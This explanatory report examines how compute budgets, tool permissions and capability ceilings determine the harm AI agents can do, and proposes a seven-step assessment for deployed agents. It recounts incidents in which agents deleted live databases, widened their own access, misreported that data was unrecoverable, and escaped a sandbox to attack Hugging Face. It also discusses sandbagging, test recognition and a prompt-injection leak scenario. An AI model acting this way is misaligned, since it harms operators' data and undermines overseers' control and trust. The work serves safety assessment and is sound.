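An agent can also use more tokens in a single attempt. In its March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with software that summarised older work to fit it in the context window. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

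*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models it examined were still improving on AISI's 71 cyber tasks at the limit of 50 million tokens. The test was lenient, counting a model as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's simulated corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest had apparently reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps.

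An agent's budget limits how long a task it can finish. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that leading models given 2.5 million tokens can complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take a human expert up to about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the limit at the same reliability rises to about 14 hours. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model finished the simulated network, which is roughly 20 hours' work for an expert. A token cap can therefore stop a model from completing a long plan that it has the skill to carry out.

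But the cap that stops one model may not stop the next. AISI's 2-hour figure describes the general trend, but its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each over 8 hours of expert work, every time with only 2.5 million tokens. Six tasks is a small sample, but a firm that had set 2.5 million tokens as a safe limit based on earlier models would have been wrong.

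These tests also favour the attacker. AISI's software notified the agents when they had succeeded, and its simulated networks had no active defenders, so failed attempts raised no alarm. The results show what an agent can do with a larger budget when nobody is defending the network.

Larger budgets also don't help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit on a programming benchmark from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points, and scores on a medical benchmark levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Feedback explains some of the difference between tasks. On a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't.

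Splitting a fixed budget into ten shorter attempts raised the average score on those questions from 42% to 61%. On difficult mathematics problems, splitting the budget made little difference on average, and three of the newest models did worse. Limiting the tokens per attempt therefore doesn't replace limiting the number of attempts, and an assessor needs to test both limits.

### What more money bought on the Erdős problems

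The effect of a spending limit is easier to isolate in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof and a failed attempt alerts nobody. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

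Money was the limit that mattered for Astra. Its two solutions took 15 and 16 hours, and its other attempts ran out of funds. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software charged Astra at another model's lower prices by mistake, so its failed attempts actually spent between $545 and $572. The error nearly doubled the budget and led to one more solution, at $405, which they left out of the score.

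Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

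The benchmark run had cost about $20,000, so spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or about 7%. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the successes would probably have covered about 13 different problems instead of five. Two problems were easy for Astra, three depended partly on luck, and the rest remained unsolved after a few more tries. Epoch AI warns that these extra attempts were unsystematic, and nobody knows what a hundred attempts on each problem would have produced.

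AI could solve some of the unsolved problems, however. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The list doesn't show whether a better model or a larger budget made this possible.

### Falling prices and cheap models

A spending cap restricts an agent less as computing gets cheaper. AISI notes that large token budgets that are prohibitively expensive today may become widely affordable. Suppose, with invented figures, that attempts are independent and that each costs $3 and succeeds 1% of the time. A $300 cap then allows 100 attempts and a 63% chance of success. If the price halves each year, the same cap allows 200 attempts and an 87% chance after one year, and 400 attempts and a 98% chance after two. If the failures instead share causes, as they did on SWE-bench Lite, each halving of the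 price would remove only about 8% of the remaining failures.

A cap on an agent's spending becomes less restrictive as token prices fall and as models do more with each token. A cap on tokens avoids the first problem but not the second. An attacker who runs a published model sets their own cap.

A weak, cheap model can be almost as dangerous as a strong, expensive one on the same budget. Suppose a small model succeeds 1% of the time at $1 per attempt, and a large one succeeds 20% of the time at $20 per attempt. With $300, the small model gets 300 attempts and a 95% chance of at least one success, while the large one gets 15 attempts and a 96% chance. An assessor who compared only single attempts would think the large model was twenty times as dangerous.

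The small and large models are equally likely to succeed only if failed attempts have no consequences. If each failure carries a 5% risk of ending the attack, the small model's chance of success falls to 17% and the large one's only to about 82%, because the small model typically fails many more times before it succeeds. Extra attempts also don't help if the small model has no chance of completing a necessary step. And *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found on a simple coding test that models trained with less compute gained less from each added attempt.

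There is evidence that many tries can make up for a weaker model. In Cuadron and Gupta's results, GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, completed 51% of chains on one try, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. With eight tries, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 78% at least once. But the researchers used hidden tests to identify the successful tries, and a user without such tests would need another way to find them.

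### When a cap binds and when it only delays

If an agent can resume where it stopped, a cap on compute only delays it. Suppose a firm allows 12 attempts a week, each with a 1% chance of breaking a restriction. The chance of a breach is 11% after one week and 95% after 25 weeks. If someone reviews the logs every week and stops the agent after any failed attempt, the chance stays at 11%. The delay helps only if someone uses it to detect the agent or repair the weakness.

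Agents can also get around limits on each attempt. An agent that saves notes can spread a long plan over many short sessions, and copies that share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, can combine many small budgets into one large one. A cap should therefore cover total use across all copies and sessions.

Caps restrict an agent much more when they limit the number of actions it can take in the world. If a bank locks an account after five wrong passwords, an intruder with a 1% chance per guess has about a 5% chance of getting in. Running more copies or paying less per token doesn't change those odds, although a better model may guess better. The accounts agent's limits on payments are stronger still, because they cap the loss even if every attempt succeeds.

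For irreversible actions, the number of attempts an agent gets may not matter. Deleting the only copy of a database takes one command and a few dozen tokens, well within any budget that allows useful work, so a token cap offers almost no protection against it. A backup the agent cannot reach would protect the data, as would a server rule that delays every deletion for a day.

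## Weak systems with powerful controls, and capable systems without them

If tools and permissions determine how much harm a system can cause, a program with no intelligence should be able to do great damage through powerful controls, and a highly capable model should do little damage without them. A stock-trading program that lost $460 million comes close to the first case, and a laboratory trial in which novices took advice from leading models comes close to the second.

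### A trading program with no model in it

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders. The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It contained no trained model. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

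Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, staff installed new code that reused the setting once used to switch Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the missed server and started Power Peg, which now had no way to stop.

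The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken a rule on controlling such risks (SEC, 2013).

The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* recommends that AI agents have automatic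 halts of this kind, known as circuit breakers.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router, which did nothing to evade them, but they left it trading while they tried to find the fault. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight's loss is strong evidence that an error can be as large as the actuator allows, regardless of the system's intelligence. A more capable system might even have lost less, since it could have stopped if it recognised that the orders were complete.

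### Agents that deleted live databases

AI coding agents have made similar mistakes on a smaller scale. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but he later complained that Replit offered no way to enforce one. The freeze therefore depended on the model following instructions.

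The agent also wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Lemkin could not restore it. The restore function worked when he tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" may also be unreliable, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason is the real cause. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

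In a later, better-documented case, a coding agent made by Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 and working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the sequence in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent found that its credentials did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

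Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had the broadest access Railway offers, although a narrower kind was available. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly deleted the volume at once. The backups also appeared gone after the deletion, but Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

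Recovery isn't always so quick. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season, erasing months of work.

These cases support the interface view in one respect, since a narrower token, an enforced freeze or a delay on deletion would have prevented or limited the damage without any change to the model. But the models involved were not weak. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the most capable models available in April 2026, and it still made a basic mistake.

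The agent's ability may have contributed to the mistake. A weaker agent might have stopped when its credentials failed, but this one looked for another way to continue and found a token that nobody had meant it to use. The deletion served no one's purpose, but the agent could carry it out only after widening its own access.

### A small network that beat champions

Some narrow systems perform a physical task extremely well. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that flies itself with the help of a small neural network. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, using a simulator and data from real flights. Swift estimated its speed and position from onboard sensors alone. It raced three human champions, including the world champions of two international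 leagues, and won several races against each.

A network that can store few facts may therefore still be better than people at a dangerous physical skill. Racing needs fast, precise control, which a small network can learn without any knowledge of chemistry, computer networks or human motives. If someone put a similar network in a weapon, the harm would depend on how well the network flew it and what the weapon carried.

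Swift could not have chosen that use itself, because it continually adjusts its flight only to get round a course that people have set up. The capacity view is consistent with this result if it is limited to the idea that small networks cannot carry out broad plans, but it does not support a general rule that small models are safe with any actuator.

### Novices with expert advice

Researchers can use biology to test what happens when a capable model can only give advice. Leading models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a person still has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of its kind, followed 153 people with little laboratory experience.

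The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory, without human guidance. Their five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

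Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a modest reduction in success, no effect or more than a doubling.

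The novices' inexperience was probably one reason good test scores did not bring more success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. But the models also made mistakes, often proposing the wrong genetic sequences or materials in one of the core tasks. Better models could remove some of these errors without improving anyone's manual skill.

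The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. The observed rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had no software for automating laboratory work, so the result could understate the effect of current systems. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

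Everyone in the trial had the equipment, so what they lacked was practical skill. The model could affect the laboratory only through a novice who had to understand its advice and carry it out.

### Who already has the means

A 2022 drug-discovery experiment shows the same gap between a design and a physical result. Researchers adapted a narrow model, normally used to help design medicines, to propose toxic molecules instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons, but nobody synthesised or tested any of them. The experiment therefore showed how easily someone could redirect the model, but not whether the new molecules were as toxic as it predicted. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* adds that the researchers used publicly available data.

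The model could suggest dangerous molecules without broad knowledge, which weakens one premise of the capacity view. But a list of molecules is harmless until someone can make them, and the people who might try have very different resources.

*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides possible misusers into three groups. Ordinary people have no specialist knowledge and can buy only consumer goods. Committed small groups may have some laboratory equipment, as the cult Aum Shinrikyo did when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. States can recruit experts, obtain industrial equipment and work for years. A model's suggestions would probably help the first group least, because its members lack nearly everything else they would need.

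In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors who intended harm. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment of its own model does not contradict the trial, which tested older models with inexperienced users.

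An invented example shows how both findings could be right. Suppose a project succeeds only if people choose a workable design and then carry it out. Novices choose a workable design 20% of the time and can carry one out 1% of the time, so they succeed 0.2% of the time. A well-equipped team chooses a workable design 60% of the time and can carry one out 50% of the time, so it succeeds 30% of the time. If a model raises the chance of choosing a workable design to 80% for both groups, the novices' success rate quadruples to 0.8%, a gain of only 0.6 percentage points. The team's success rate rises by a third to 40%, a gain of ten points.

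A small effect among novices is poor evidence that a model is safe to release to everyone, because some users already have the skills and equipment that novices lack.

### How an error differs from adaptive pursuit

Knight's router and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 both did things their operators did not want. The router repeated one faulty procedure, while the agents found a new route to the internet after engineers had closed the old one.

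The difference affects how long harm continues. For a continuing error like Knight's, let K be the most damage possible through the actuator, r the damage per minute, and T the number of minutes until someone stops it. If the damage accumulates at a steady rate, then

harm from the error = the smaller of K and r × T.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. This figure is rough because the pace probably varied. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so no person could have made T short enough to help.

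An agent pursuing a goal can change the quantities on the right-hand side. It can increase T by hiding its actions or finding another route when someone blocks the first. It can increase K by obtaining more passwords or control of more machines. A more capable agent is likely to be better at both, so the capability ceiling matters more here than it does for an error.

Stix and colleagues draw a related distinction between the severity and persistence of a loss of control. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence depends on how hard the harm is to interrupt. An error can be extremely severe, but it doesn't involve the system working out what its operators are doing, which would make the harm harder to interrupt.

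The boundary is less clear for language-model agents than for conventional software. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes makes matters worse while trying to repair it. The PocketOS agent got past a credential problem before it deleted anything, so it could adapt to an obstacle. But there is no sign that it tried to stop Crane or Railway from recovering the data. An assessor can test for this by blocking an unwanted action and observing whether the agent stops, repeats it or finds another way to achieve the same result.

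### Whether a catastrophe requires adaptation

The best reason to think that catastrophes usually require adaptation is that societies have many defences and strengthen them once harm begins. Banks freeze accounts, engineers disconnect machines, and health authorities isolate patients. A program that does the same thing regardless of how people respond will usually run into one of these defences before the harm becomes catastrophic.

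Independent safeguards also stop errors much more reliably than they stop an adaptive opponent. Suppose a dangerous command must get past three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, a random bad command gets past all three about one time in a million. An adaptive opponent could test the safeguards separately, or wait until one is out of service, so its chance of success could be much higher. But an error can also get past all three if they share a cause of failure, such as the same faulty update.

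However, adaptation is not always necessary. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly causes faults in others. When a power line fails, for instance, its load moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and fail too. Stix and colleagues note that the nuclear industry can use "loss of control" to mean a chain reaction that leads to an explosion, as at Chernobyl. This can happen even though a reactor has no ability to outwit its operators. They advise anyone deploying AI to check for failures that could cascade through connected systems, including systems that don't use AI.

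A second exception could arise when many organisations use the same agent. The hypothetical agent in the accounts department can misdirect at most £70,000 between weekly checks. If 10,000 firms used the same agent with the same limits, and a faulty update affected all of them on the same day, the total loss could reach £700 million before anyone checked. Every firm's limit would have worked as intended, and no agent would have needed to adapt, because the scale would come from the number of copies.

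Weapons are an exception for a different reason, since the weapon itself supplies the destructive power. A mistaken command to launch a missile does the same immediate damage whether it comes from a simple program or a highly capable model. People usually limit the harm from an error by noticing it and acting, but here their response could increase the harm if the other side took the launch for a deliberate attack and retaliated.

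Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals, ordinary malfunctions could still cause loss of control, provided the systems had enough access. They present the argument as theoretical and do not estimate how likely this is. None of the accidents described here came close to that scale. Knight's loss was the largest, and it had a limited effect on the wider economy.

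A low capability ceiling is poor protection when a model directly controls weapons or tightly coupled infrastructure. The low ceiling makes a deliberate escape less likely, but the model can still send a wrong command. An agent that issues 1,000 commands a day and gets 99.9% of them right will make about one mistake a day, so its safety depends on how much harm the worst of those mistakes could cause.

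## How to assess both in a deployed agent

A firm preparing to deploy an agent needs to know what the model could do at its best and what its tools would allow at its worst. An assessment that covers both has seven steps:

1. Define the system as the firm will deploy it.
2. List its affordances, permissions and limits.
3. Estimate the model's ceiling with generous tools and strong elicitation.
4. Test the agent with the tools it will really have.
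5. Test in a contained copy whether it can gain access that nobody gave it.
6. Calculate the loss from the worst sequence of actions that its permissions allow.
7. Decide which changes will reopen the assessment.

In the earlier notation, the fifth step is to look for other interfaces in R(m, a) that would make L(a) the wrong figure, and the sixth is to calculate L(a). The example throughout is an invented online shop that wants an agent to answer customers' complaints and issue refunds.

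### Describing the agent and its access

A test result applies only to the system tested, so the assessor starts by describing that system exactly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) divides this description into identity conditions and operational context. Identity conditions identify the model by its name and version, whether anyone has fine-tuned it, and, if the developer discloses them, its architecture and parameters. The operational context covers the model's settings, tools, token or query budget, and hardware, as well as how people access it.

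The shop should add the system prompt, the scaffold, the agent's memory and the number of copies it will run. It should also specify an exact model version, because if it asks its supplier for "the latest model", the model may change without anyone at the shop deciding to change it.

Next comes the list of what the agent can reach:

| Tool | Limit | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read customers' messages | Support inbox only | Mail server |
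| Look up customers' records | No changes | Database server |
| Send email | Customers only | An instruction in the system prompt |
| Issue refunds | €50 per refund | Payment service |

The email limit is much weaker than the others because it depends on the model following an instruction. Staff can check the other three without a model by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to issue a €51 refund, edit a test record and open another inbox. A similar check on a spare volume might have shown PocketOS that its access token could also delete data.

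A list of tools can still leave out affordances, such as passwords stored on the agent's computer, a free-text note attached to a refund, or staff who act on what the agent writes. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of advanced models a broader checklist. It covers tools, computing power, the ability to run many copies, the amount of human oversight, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems. An assessor can ask about each item, though no checklist can guarantee that the resulting list of affordances is complete.

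### Why a review of each tool misses combinations

Three of the shop's tools look harmless on their own, but together they let the agent leak customers' records. A stranger could write to the support inbox and hide a request for another customer's address and order history in the message. To carry out the request, the agent must read the message, look up the record and email it to the stranger. If the shop removes any one of those tools, this leak cannot happen. A reviewer who examined the tools one at a time or in pairs would therefore approve all three.

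Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this point. The framework describes a system by the capabilities it starts with and a list of rules for combining them. The shop's rule would be:

{read messages, look up records, send email} → leak a record.

A rule applies only when the system has everything on the rule's left side. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. An assessor finds it by starting with A, adding the result of every rule that applies, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden results.

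For the shop, the closure of any two tools contains only those two, so each pair is safe, but the closure of all three includes the leak. Two safe sets can therefore combine into an unsafe one, which is what Spera means by calling safety non-compositional. Spera's proof uses a smaller case, with two harmless capabilities and one rule that produces something forbidden when both are present.

The result also applies to combinations of agents. If one agent can read messages and look up records and another can send email, neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if they exchange messages. An assessor should therefore treat agents that can communicate as one system.

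Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades, but the framework is still useful because it provides an efficient way to check for them. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Instead of checking each group separately, an assessor who has written down the rules can apply them once to the full set of tools, and the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the list of rules. Listing every minimal dangerous set, meaning one that becomes safe if the assessor removes any single capability, can take much longer because the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.

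The method finds only combinations that somebody has written a rule for, and a capable model may use one that the assessor does not know about. Spera reports that 42.6% of the multi-tool task records examined contained joint conditions of this kind. That figure is less reliable than the proof, because the paper is inconsistent about whether it used two datasets or four. A provisional patent covers the method, so Spera has a commercial interest in it.

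The shop could block the leak and still keep email by replacing the email tool with one that sends only to the address on the record the agent has open. But if someone later gives the agent a tool for updating customers' contact details, the agent could put the stranger's address on the record and send the email there. A reviewer who looked only at the new tool would see a routine way to correct a misspelt address.

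### Estimating the model's ceiling

This step shows what kinds of attack the shop's limits might have to withstand. Evaluators give the model more than it will have in deployment, such as a command line, web access, a large token budget, several scaffolds and repeated attempts. Then, in a simulation, they directly ask it to do what the shop wants to prevent. They might ask it to find a flaw in a copy of the payment service, or to persuade a person playing the manager to raise its refund limit.

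Samwald and colleagues say a developer's evaluators must use state-of-the-art elicitation and get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could. The evaluators must also match the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to use. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can check whether software faults or refusals have lowered the scores. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days enough to design, run and analyse the tests for most risks and methods.

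The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what eight developers reported about their own tests. Reported measures included flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Few shops could do this work. A customer of a closed model usually cannot get a version without safeguards, so the shop has to rely partly on the developer's published tests. It should treat the best published result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

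Even thorough tests can badly underestimate a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. An assessor who had taken the first score as the model's ceiling would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 14.

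Tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this is less of a problem for assessing misuse, because evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers can. Evaluators may have advantages, such as permission to fine-tune the model, but they lose these if someone publishes or steals the weights. For a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to get close to its true limit, and there is no accepted way to tell whether they have.

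A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart note that fine-tuning may bring out a hidden skill if people have examples of that skill to train on. They don't expect fine-tuning to work for skills that no human has, such as finding a new type of software flaw.

Their evidence is from 2024, when models were much weaker, but models still recognise tests. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the paper describing their test and planned around a check they expected. A model that can reason about how evaluators score it could also make itself look weak, though these agents were not trying to.

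Failed attempts to elicit a higher score still provide some evidence about a model's capability ceiling. If several independent teams use different scaffolds and ten times the budget, and the score hardly moves, the true ceiling is probably not far above it, though one new scaffold could overturn that conclusion. Samwald and colleagues therefore require developers to add a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that fail, but let developers decide how large the margin should be.

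Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers write down the assumptions behind their tests and let outside experts review them. Three apply to an existing model:

- the assessor has considered every important way the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test task would also fail the real one;
- the evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability.

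The second assumption could easily be false for the refund agent. A model that fails to find a flaw in the payment service may still get more money out of it by persuading an employee. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development of high-risk systems if the developer cannot justify its assumptions. That would be excessive for a shop with small refunds, but a written list of assumptions would still help the next assessor see what to recheck.

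### Testing with real tools and in a contained copy

The main thing to measure is how often the agent makes mistakes with its real tools. The shop could give it 500 old complaints for which staff know the right answer. A model that errs 2% of the time would make about ten mistakes, and one that errs 0.2% of the time would make about one. But the better model has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model never errs. The set should also include hostile messages, missing records and customers who keep arguing.

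This test can show how the agent usually behaves in its job, but it is unlikely to reveal rare actions, or deliberate ones that the agent takes only in unusual circumstances. Comparing the result with the ceiling is still useful. If the model can break into the simulated payment service with a command line but not with its four tools, the shop's safety depends on the agent never getting a command line.

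To test that, the shop needs a copy of its environment with fake customers, fake money and no connection to the outside world. The copy should run the same software versions as the real environment so that it has the same flaws, including undiscovered ones. The assessor can also add openings, such as an old file containing an administrator's password or the account of an employee who can grant access.

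An assessor can use two kinds of run. In the first, the assessor tells the agent to get around its refund limit, to test whether it can. In the second, the assessor gives the agent an ordinary complaint that it cannot resolve within the limit, to test whether it looks for a way around the limit without being told to.

An escape proves that the agent can get out of that environment, but without one the assessor can say only how rare escapes are likely to be. After 300 independent runs without an escape, the true rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of staying inside every time. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 complaints would escape about ten times. Barnett and Thiergart describe a similar limitation of "honeypots", tests that offer a model an apparently unobserved chance to do harm. A honeypot can catch a model that takes the chance, but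 a model that declines may have recognised the test.

The assessor can make the test harder for the agent to recognise by using real complaints with the personal details changed. After launch, staff can compare the agent's live records with those from the test copy of the shop. If the agent tries blocked actions more often in the real shop, it may have recognised the test, or the copy may have lacked something that prompts the behaviour.

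This kind of test can cause harm. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during evaluations. So the copy should have no physical route to the internet and no working passwords for real systems, and someone who can switch the machines off should watch the runs.

### Calculating the worst permitted loss

Once the assessor knows which limits hold, they can calculate what the agent could lose within them. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 refunds before anyone reviews them, and every wrong refund costs the full amount allowed. The average loss from mistakes is

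number of refunds × error rate × cap per refund.

For the weaker model with a €50 cap, that is 1,000 × 0.02 × €50 = €1,000. The shop is also considering a stronger model and a cap of €10,000:

| Cap per refund | Weaker model, 2% wrong | Stronger model, 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| €50 | €1,000 | €100 |
| €10,000 | €200,000 | €20,000 |

Switching to the stronger model cuts the average loss to a tenth, but raising the cap multiplies it by 200. If the shop did both because the new model seemed trustworthy, its average loss would rise from €1,000 to €20,000. The actual loss could be much higher than the average. The stronger model would make two mistakes on average, but it has about a 5% chance of making five or more, which would cost at least €50,000 with the higher cap.

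These figures assume that the agent is trying to issue the right refunds. Suppose instead that it starts trying to issue refunds whether or not they are due, perhaps because the shop rewards it for closing complaints and refunds close them quickly. A customer demands €5,000. The payment service rejects any refund above €50, so the agent issues 100 refunds of €50, and the service approves them all because each is within the cap.

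The stronger model is more dangerous if the service rejects refund requests that repeat a reason. The weaker model runs out of reasons after ten refunds, which cost €500. The stronger model invents a new reason every time and uses all 1,000 refunds, which cost €50,000. Its greater capability cuts the loss from mistakes to a tenth but makes the loss from deliberate splitting 100 times larger.

The largest permitted loss is 1,000 × €50 = €50,000 with the lower cap and €10 million with the higher one. Both totals depend on the shop reviewing refunds after every 1,000. If it reviews them every ten days instead, an agent that issues one refund a second could issue 864,000 between reviews and lose €43.2 million at €50 each.

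A limit on the daily total closes this gap. Suppose genuine refunds usually come to about €1,000 a day, and the payment service stops issuing refunds at €1,500. The agent can then lose at most €15,000 in ten days, however it splits the refunds and whichever model it uses. The limit must cover all copies of the agent together. On busy days, some customers will have to wait for staff to approve their refunds.

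In the worst case, a permitted sequence of actions could leak customers' records as well as lose money. A limit on refunds doesn't prevent leaks, so the assessor has to estimate that loss separately, for instance from the number of records the agent can look up in a day.

The size of the worst loss can guide how much testing to do. If the shop can bear a loss of €15,000 and the agent cannot change the daily total, the shop does not need to know exactly how capable the model is. If the worst permitted loss would ruin the shop, it should tighten the limits first. Better test scores are a poor reason to accept that risk, because they may underestimate what the model can do.

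### Changes that reopen the assessment

An assessment is no longer valid when the system it describes changes. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any decision that expands an AI system's affordances. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to set trigger points for short, often automated tests, based on factors such as elapsed time, user access, the computing power available to the model in use, and its affordances. Worrying results should lead to a fuller assessment. Developers must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

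The shop could decide in advance what each change requires:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Estimate of the ceiling, tests with real tools, tests in the contained copy |
| New tool or wider permission | List of access, check for combinations, tests in the contained copy, worst permitted loss |
| Larger token budget or more copies | Estimate of the ceiling at the new budget, tests in the contained copy, worst permitted loss |
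| Incident or near miss | Whatever the incident showed to be wrong |

The shop should also repeat the assessment at set intervals, because it can easily miss changes that others make. The supplier of a tool may add functions to it under the same name, or someone may publish a scaffold that lets the model do much more. Samwald and colleagues require developers to review their overall risk framework at least every 12 months, but a firm whose agents change monthly will need to check more often.

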